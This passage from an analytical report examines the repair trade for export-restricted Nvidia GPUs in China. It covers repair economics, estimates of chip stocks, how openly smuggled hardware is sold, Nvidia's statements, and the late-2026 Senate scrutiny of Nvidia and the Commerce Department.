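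Those fees are consistent with each other, since 10% of the price of a GPU that originally cost 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (roughly $14,000 to $28,000) is 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. An H100's price would probably be somewhat above that range.

The repair volumes are harder to check. A workshop with a dozen or more technicians could plausibly handle 500 repairs a month, or about 23 per working day. That many repairs would bring in 5 to 10 million yuan a month, enough to justify setting up a new company.

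The larger firm's test room has space for 256 servers, but this is weak evidence of how many GPUs it repairs. That many servers would hold 2,048 GPUs, as many as the firm could repair in four months at full capacity. Filling the room with H100 servers at 2.8 million yuan each, about the price in the 2024 loan records, would cost about 717 million yuan, six times the firm's maximum annual revenue. The firm presumably owns only a few servers, or tests GPUs in machines that customers send in.

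Reuters' sources were anonymous, so they had little to gain from boasting, but they may have guessed wrong about their competitors. Many repair shops may be like the one GamersNexus filmed, which works on restricted GPUs only sometimes. If so, more than a dozen places in China can fix an A100, but most of them handle far fewer than 500 AI chips a month.

Little has come out about the trade since then. It is unclear how many firms there are in late 2026, or whether they have raised their fees as GPU prices rose. There also seem to be no published figures on repairs of B200s or B300s in China.

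### When a repair is worth the money

An A100 server cost about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 and up to 600,000 in June 2026. Dividing those prices by the server's eight GPUs gives about 25,000 and up to 75,000 yuan per GPU. A repair costing 10,000 to 20,000 yuan would therefore be 40 to 80 percent of the GPU's value at the old price and 13 to 27 percent at the highest new price.

This assumes that the July 2025 fees still applied and that GPUs make up all of a server's value. If GPUs make up 80 percent of the value, the shares rise to 50–100 percent at the old price and 17–33 percent at the new one.

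The table applies the same fees to other GPUs. For the B300, it uses the smaller firm's 10 percent fee and a factory price of about 4 million yuan per server, a figure Leiphone got from a Chinese computing provider.

| GPU | Value per GPU (yuan) | Repair fee (yuan) | Fee as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, late 2025 | 25,000 | 10,000 to 20,000 | 40 to 80% |
| A100, June 2026 | 75,000 | 10,000 to 20,000 | 13 to 27% |
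| A100 80 GB card, November 2026 | 133,000 | 10,000 to 20,000 | 7 to 15% |
| H100, 2024 | 350,000 | 10,000 to 20,000 | 3 to 6% |
| B300, November 2026 | 2,750,000 | 50,000 (hypothetical) | 2% |

华商网's *NVIDIA显卡限制惨遭破解* (2026) reports quotes of $20,000 or more for some 80 GB A100 cards. These quotes are in dollars and may not come from China, but they suggest that an eighth of the price of a cheap A100 server is a low estimate for the 80 GB version.

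The A100 is the only chip here whose repair fee could have deterred owners. If a workshop charges 15,000 yuan whether or not the repair works, and a working A100 is worth 25,000 yuan, the repair is worthwhile only if it has at least a 60 percent chance of success. If the chip is worth 75,000 yuan, a 20 percent chance is enough. A company that left a dead A100 unrepaired in 2025 may therefore have had good reason to repair it in 2026.

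The repair fee for an H100 is small compared with the GPU's rental income. H100 servers rented for about 76,000 yuan a month in China in August 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market. That is 9,500 yuan per GPU, enough to cover even a 20,000-yuan repair in about two months.

What matters more is the time a server stands idle and the GPUs that nobody can fix. At one repair per GPU every two to five years, the interval that people in the trade gave Reuters, a server with eight H100s needs 1.6 to 4 repairs a year. Here is a rough annual budget, assuming that each fault stops the whole server for a week and that one GPU in five is beyond repair:

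| Expense | Yuan per server per year | Share of annual rent |
|---|---|---|
| Repair fees, at 15,000 yuan | 24,000 to 60,000 | 3 to 7% |
| Lost rent, at 17,500 yuan a week | 28,000 to 70,000 | 3 to 8% |
| Replacing GPUs beyond repair, at 350,000 yuan | 112,000 to 280,000 | 12 to 31% |

The total is between 18 and 45 percent of the rent, mostly for replacements. At the top of that range, Nvidia's argument that unsupported data centers don't pay would have some merit. But operators of the Delta supercomputer replaced only about 0.8 percent of its H100s per year. If GPUs in China failed as rarely, an owner who replaced every failed GPU instead of trying to repair it would spend only about 2.5 percent of the rent. Neither firm gave a figure for the share of failed GPUs that Chinese workshops manage to repair.

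### From repairs to a number of chips

Repair figures can also give a rough idea of how many of these GPUs China has:

GPUs in use = repairs per year × years between repairs

At full capacity, the two firms repair 700 GPUs a month, or 8,400 a year. If each GPU needs one repair every two to five years, their customers have between 16,800 and 42,000 GPUs.

TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* applies the larger firm's rate of 500 repairs a month to all 12 or so companies. That makes 72,000 repairs a year and would imply 144,000 to 360,000 GPUs in use. But the larger firm was busy enough to need a second company, so it is probably one of the biggest in the trade. Its rate is a poor estimate for the ten or so firms that Reuters didn't describe.

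| Assumption | Repairs per year | GPUs in use, one repair every 2 years | GPUs in use, one repair every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms at half capacity | 4,200 | 8,400 | 21,000 |
| Two firms at full capacity | 8,400 | 16,800 | 42,000 |
| The same, plus ten firms at 100 a month each | 20,400 | 40,800 | 102,000 |
| Twelve firms at 500 a month each | 72,000 | 144,000 | 360,000 |

The highest figure is 43 times the lowest, and even the lowest might be too high, because "up to 500" is what the firm can repair in a good month. Its average could be well under half of that.

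The interval between repairs is a bigger problem. Delta's replacement rate for H100s works out to one replacement per GPU every 125 years. At that rate, 8,400 repairs a year would mean more than a million GPUs in use, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of only 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. There are three plausible explanations. GPUs may break far more often in China than on Delta, the firms may repair far fewer than they could, or much of their work may be on faults, such as a worn fan, for which Delta's operators would never have replaced a GPU.

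The calculation could also undercount chips, because large data centers may repair their own GPUs or throw them away, so workshops never see them. It works for a fleet of any age if GPUs fail at random. But if they mostly wear out after at least two years, the chips repaired in July 2025 would have been in use since mid-2023 or earlier, before nearly all of the smuggling in Epoch AI's estimate, and the calculation would miss most of the chips in China.

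Reuters reasonably wrote that the boom in repairs supports the view that a significant amount of smuggling has taken place. Chivers (2025), in *Nvidia repair work reveals China smuggling*, wrote that the news "demonstrates the level of smuggling", but it can't, because a rise in repairs in 2025 could simply mean that chips from 2021 to 2023 were getting old.

Many of those older chips weren't smuggled. TechPowerUp reports that ByteDance bought many datacenter GPUs from the A100's generation before the restrictions. The H100s are better evidence of smuggling, since all of them arrived after the ban. If the firms "predominantly" fix H100s, then H100s make up more than half of their work, and at full capacity their customers would have at least 8,400 to 21,000 of them.

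The two firms' lower estimate of 16,800 H100s is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes invoices showing that the Chinese company Sharetronic obtained almost 300 restricted servers worth $92 million. At eight GPUs per server, that is about 2,400 GPUs, and seven companies of that size would have 16,800. But reports of individual purchases had already shown that China has thousands of restricted GPUs, and the repair figures aren't enough to determine whether it has 50,000 or 500,000.

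The number of repair firms is also uncertain. Two of the firms estimated to Reuters that there were "around a dozen" in all of China. The Decoder's headline, *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*, changed that estimate to a minimum and placed all of the firms in Shenzhen.

### How repair weakens the controls

Export controls limit how many new chips arrive but don't directly affect those already in China. Those chips go out of use only when they fail or become too slow to be worth running. Repair slows the losses from failure, so a given cut in smuggling takes longer to reduce China's computing power.

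The failure rate determines how much longer repairs keep the stock of chips working. The next table starts with 100,000 GPUs, assumes no more arrive, and shows how many still work after three years.

| GPUs that fail each year | No repairs | Half repaired | 80% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Delta's H100s) | 97,600 | 98,800 | 99,500 |
| 20% (once every 5 years) | 51,200 | 72,900 | 88,500 |
| 50% (once every 2 years) | 12,500 | 42,200 | 72,900 |

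If the trade's figures for GPU failure are right, repair is one of the main things keeping older GPUs in service. At Delta's failure rate, almost all of them would survive three years without repair. People in the trade see mostly broken GPUs, so the true figure is probably between the first two rows.

Repair has so far added much less than smuggling. If the two firms worked at full capacity and fixed 80 percent of the GPUs they received, they would return about 6,700 to service each year. Those GPUs would fill 840 servers, roughly as many as Gate of the Era seems to have sold in a few months of 2025. In computing power, they would equal about 1.4 percent of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in that year. Even a dozen firms with 500 repairs a month each would add about 12 percent of the smuggled amount.

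These shares would grow if smuggling declined. Suppose the tighter US rules cut the inflow in 2027 to a tenth of its 2025 level, or 48,000 H100-equivalents. The two firms' 6,700 GPUs would then equal 14 percent of that inflow, if they were all H100s. A shortage would also raise prices and make harder repairs worth attempting, as happened with the A100, so the controls would bring some dead chips back into use.

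Old chips also stay useful for longer than many investors expected. 中华网 reports that CoreWeave, an American cloud company, recently signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, about nine years after Nvidia launched them. According to Leiphone, Stephen Balaban, chief technology officer of the cloud company Lambda, said that the H100s Lambda installed in 2023 now rent for more than when they were new. Both companies operate outside China, and their customers can rent newer chips. Chinese customers have fewer alternatives, so they should be at least as willing to rent an old GPU.

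The US government can do little about the workshops, because BIS can't enforce General Prohibition Ten against technicians in Shenzhen. American lawmakers have proposed requiring chips to transmit their location after sale. That might help stop new servers from reaching China, but it would probably do nothing about H100s that have been there since 2023.

The more serious limits on repair are technical. Repair can't give China more GPUs than have already entered the country, and it uses up some of them for parts. When a technician moves a processor to a donor board, two broken cards become one working card. GPUs with a dead processor or a bad memory stack usually can't be saved. Ekoi advertises replacing single memory stacks on H100s and H200s. If Chinese workshops could do that reliably, they could save many more H100s, but an undated advert is weak evidence that anyone can.

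Repair helps inference more than training, because a repaired GPU is no faster than it was before. A company that keeps 1,000 H100s running until 2029 can still serve users with them, but it falls further behind a competitor that trains on newer chips.

B300s will be harder for the workshops to repair. Ekoi refuses B200s because Nvidia's warranty still covers them. There is no such warranty in China, so an owner whose B300 fails has lost a part worth 2.75 million yuan at November prices and would gladly pay 50,000 yuan, or several times that, to have it repaired. But most B300s in China are about a year old or less, so there can't be many dead ones to take parts from. A B300 server for testing would cost 22 million yuan, which is between two and four and a half months of the larger Shenzhen firm's maximum revenue.

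## How openly the trade is conducted

One Chinese repair firm shows off its premises in social media adverts, yet the repairers who spoke to Reuters in July 2025 would not give their names. A trade can be open in some ways and secretive in others, so it helps to separate four measures:

- **Public advertising:** whether a stranger can find an offer without an introduction.
- **Ease of first contact:** how quickly a stranger who asks gets a price.
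- **Willingness to be named:** whether sellers let a reporter publish their name or show their face.
- **Paper trail:** whether deals leave records of the parties, the goods and the price.

### The four measures, 2023 to 2026

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | About 40 A100 sellers on one procurement site | 132 listings for H100s and H200s on three big websites | Restricted cards all over Alibaba | Cards on Alibaba, chips on Telegram; B300 servers mostly through brokers |
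| First contact | A discreet question at a stall | The Wall Street Journal contacted 25 sellers | Many sellers answered messages, often in confusion | A denial, then quotes after a few calls |
| Names | Sellers anonymous, two buyers named | Nicknames such as "Brother Jiang" | Two middlemen on camera; repairers anonymous | A few names in the press; most informants anonymous |
| Paper trail | Mostly sellers' word | Customs filings, loan records | Sales contracts, invoices, tenders | Contracts, bank loans, tenders |

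Advertising has spread the most. In 2023, stalls in Huaqiangbei did not display the chips, and buyers had to ask for them. In 2025, Steve Burke of GamersNexus searched Alibaba for restricted GPUs by name and found them "everywhere", he told ChinaTalk. B300 servers are an exception, because their owners deal with buyers through brokers and keep the stock in warehouses.

It is still easy to get a price for a restricted server, as a Washington Post reporter did in November 2026 after an initial denial. Seeing the server is much harder, because owners fear informers and a photograph of a serial number could probably lead Nvidia or US investigators to the company that first bought the machine.

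Sellers have been least willing to give their names. Burke's two main middlemen agreed to appear on camera because they were curious about how Western media work, but this was unusual. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, had tried for years to get guests from mainland China and failed. According to GamersNexus, Burke's team was thrown out of a warehouse, and one of their informants on smuggling went by the name "5". A testing firm in Taiwan let Burke see Nvidia systems bound for China but did not let him film them.

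In 2026 the four people who told Pan and colleagues about B300 prices insisted on anonymity because the matter was sensitive. Caijing named several brokers that year, though Chinese magazines often change informants' names. Fear of the United States explains only part of this caution. The repairers also worried about Chinese authorities, who tax imports and want companies to buy domestic chips.

Deals have left more records as they have become larger. In 2026 a Beijing bank reportedly accepted 32 B300 servers as collateral for a loan, which it would hardly have done if it expected Chinese officials to confiscate them. But most such records are private, and journalists saw them only through leaks. Some published military tenders disguised Nvidia chips as part of an order for Chinese servers. Large technology companies rent their GPUs partly to keep the hardware out of their accounts.

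The trade was more open in 2025 than in 2023, but the most expensive part of it has probably become more guarded since. The comparison is rough because the reporters looked for different goods. Burke wanted a card that costs a few thousand dollars, while the Post asked about a $3 million server, whose owner has more to lose from publicity in any year.

### From open sale to weak enforcement

News reports often treat open sale as a sign that Washington doesn't enforce its export controls. Ferreira blames "uneven enforcement", along with gray-market trading, for the ease of finding Blackwell chips in China. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

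1. Sellers in Shenzhen offer restricted chips to strangers, in breach of a law that binds them.
2. US agencies could stop these sellers if they tried.
3. The sellers that strangers can find account for much of the trade.
4. So the United States is not seriously enforcing its controls.

Selling restricted Nvidia hardware in China is illegal only under US law. China does not treat the sale as an offense, so sellers there have little reason to hide it. Their openness therefore doesn't show how strictly the US enforces its export controls.

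US agencies have no police powers in Shenzhen, and the penalties they can impose from abroad hardly affect a small trader.

The number of visible sellers does not track the size of the trade. In the summer of 2026, a shortage of servers pushed up prices, which drew crowds of brokers to Shenzhen and made the trade more conspicuous. Large distributors have little need to advertise.

Defenders of the controls can reply that enforcement takes place at borders and in the countries servers pass through on the way to China. Successful enforcement means fewer servers arrive and prices rise, but a dealer who has one can offer it as openly as before. The premium on B300 servers supports this reply. It was small in late 2025 and very large a year later, but sellers were easy to find at both times.

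Enforcement was probably weak in 2025, but open selling was a poor reason to think so, and the low price was much better evidence. Finding B300 servers in stock for immediate delivery at close to the US price would also be evidence that the controls aren't working.

Openness is better evidence in places where the authorities can act. GamersNexus describes a smuggler it calls "The Plug", who was within reach of American police as he drove around several western US states with a GPU testing rig in his Toyota Prius. An employee at the Taiwanese testing firm told Burke where the systems were going as if it were no secret. That suggests the firm had little fear of Taiwanese prosecutors in 2025, a year before they charged nine people in the B300 case, although the evidence is a single employee's remark.

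### What Nvidia has said

When asked whether smugglers divert its chips on a large scale, Nvidia has often talked instead about whether a diverted system is worth buying. These are separate questions, because a system can be a bad investment and still reach China in large numbers if buyers disagree or have no better choice.

In early 2025 Nvidia questioned whether traders had the Blackwell systems they offered. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Nvidia was in a dispute over exports with Anthropic, an American AI developer. Anthropic had mentioned smugglers who hid chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia called such stories "tall tales". Schneider pointed out that police have photographed such seizures. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also argued that nobody could fit a Grace Blackwell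 system in a pocket, and Burke replied that it fits in a crate.

In the summer of 2025 Nvidia argued that data centers built from smuggled parts are unprofitable, and after two arrests in California it called smuggling a "non-starter". Burke found this unconvincing, because the Justice Department alleged that the smugglers had made tens of millions of dollars before anyone caught them.

By April 2026 Nvidia was no longer disputing that diversion happened. It told Pan and colleagues that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure", that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". Repairers in China confirm the claim about service. The claim about enforcement was more plausible than it would have been a few months earlier, because the price of a B300 server had since risen by three-quarters.

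Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). According to him, the diversion happens after Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers and they sell servers to data centers and cloud companies. He said of the chips' final users, "obviously they're not my customers". He did not concede that diversion was large, but estimates that don't rely on his testimony put it at hundreds of thousands of chips.

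*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of misleading the public with earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang answered, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, had not diverted chips to China. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed seemed to "not want us to look at some of the boxes" during inspections of its data centers.

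Nvidia was worried enough in June to give up a large customer, but in August it was still telling the public that smuggling was a non-starter. Huang may be describing his belief honestly, since a customer who hides boxes has not necessarily smuggled anything.

GamersNexus' Steve Burke asked nearly everyone he interviewed whether Nvidia knew about the trade and cared to control it. Four or five of them answered with the same Chinese idiom, "open one eye and close the other", which means to turn a blind eye.

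The traders' repeated use of the same idiom is weak evidence of what Nvidia's managers know, because the idiom is common, everyone was answering the same question, and small traders have no inside knowledge. Their accounts are better evidence that Nvidia had never given them any trouble. The company also had little financial reason to look closely, because it earns the same from a server that stays in Malaysia as from one that goes on to Shenzhen.

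Nvidia has since developed Fleet Intelligence, which helps verify the identity and location of its chips. Huang told the senators that not all customers or countries would accept it. If acceptance is voluntary, smugglers' front companies are the customers most likely to refuse.

### Whether a diverted server pays

The return on a server depends mainly on when the owner bought it. The table shows what an owner who rents out a B300 server would earn in three years, after expenses of 20,000 yuan a month. For the first two purchases, it uses the highest rent reported in China in April 2026, 190,000 yuan a month. For the last, it uses 280,000 yuan a month, the rate outside China in late November.

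| Bought | Price (million yuan) | Income over three years (million yuan) | Resale value needed to break even (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 | 6.1 | None |
| April 2026 | 7 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| November 2026 | 22 | 9.4 | 12.6 |

These figures assume steady rents and no breakdowns. The owner who bought in late 2025 could lose 31 percent of the rent to breakdowns and still recover the purchase price, even if the server was worthless after three years. Breakdowns would cost that much only if GPUs failed about as often as Chinese repairers say, and the true rate is likely lower. So Nvidia's warning was probably wrong for most of these early buyers.

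It is much more convincing for someone who pays 22 million yuan. If one GPU fails and no workshop can fix it, replacing it costs almost ten months' rent from the whole server. Most of the risk still comes from the purchase price, because even with a full warranty, the owner would need to resell the server for more than half of what it cost.

Nvidia compares smuggled systems with fully supported ones, which buyers in China can't order. The alternatives for a company that will use the servers itself are a Chinese chip that may be out of stock, a rental, or a delay. In mid-2025, a smuggled B200 server offered about five times as much computing power for the money as a legal H20 server, enough to make up for many repairs. Continued purchases are weaker evidence that diversion pays, because some buyers in 2026 were hoarding servers or hoping to resell them.

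### The reaction in Washington

The political dispute began on October 29, 2026, when the New York Times published a report about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It said US intelligence officials suspected Alice Huang, an executive linked to Megaspeed, of passing information to Beijing, and that Megaspeed was suspected of steering chips to China. According to ChinaTechNews' *AI and spies* (2026), Jensen Huang admitted an extramarital affair on November 8 and resigned on November 12. It also reports that China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations baseless and that Beijing accused Washington of using them as a pretext for a technological "blockade".

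Nvidia had reinstated Huang by November 24, and five Democratic senators responded with the *Joint statement from Senators Coons, Warren, Wyden, Reed, Cantwell on Nvidia decision* (2026).

At the December hearing, both parties used the reports to demand tighter control. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and the diversion of chips to Chinese-owned companies. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Warren asking in her opening remarks why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security. Huang argued that Nvidia should be free to sell older chips in China if the government allowed it. Katie Britt, a Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable".

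Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, drew much of the criticism, some of it for delay. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on November 11, citing their sources, that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia chips three times while Lutnick stalled. BIS announced the remote access rule five days later.

Other critics pointed to Lutnick's friendship with Huang and to Lutnick's business past. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026) notes that Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment bank Lutnick ran before joining the government, held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock when he was nominated. The holding is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show that he protected Nvidia.

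The most serious allegations are about enforcement. A source in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) says smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. Raw Story's *Lutnick's 'completely inappropriate' move put chip-smuggling cops on security duty* (2026) relays a report in The Atlantic that the department moved export-enforcement agents to Lutnick's personal security detail after some of his regular guards quit.

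If accurate, these accounts are far better evidence of weak enforcement than any offer in Huaqiangbei, because they concern officials who had the power to act. But they rely heavily on insiders, and some cases clearly went ahead, including the March 2026 charges against a Supermicro co-founder.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said that Lutnick knew about warnings of smuggling and "did nothing about it", according to Martínez and Al-Waheidi (2026), in *Sen. Van Hollen on Nvidia scandal*. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, said Lutnick should resign or be fired if he approved sales of high-end Nvidia chips to China, according to Raw Story's *GOP lawmaker fires warning shot at Howard Lutnick* (2026). Bacon's complaint differs from Van Hollen's because it concerns approved sales. The administration openly licensed the H200, while smugglers sell without approval.

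The administration says it is already restricting the trade. White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton told Newsweek that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies", and that this policy was not new. According to Stan, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the November rules were meant to "close off indirect access", including smuggling through Southeast Asia. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

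None of these replies addresses the claim that the Commerce Department let cases die. Lutnick may have to address it soon, because the Senate committee wants him to testify on December 17 and has authorized a subpoena in case he refuses.
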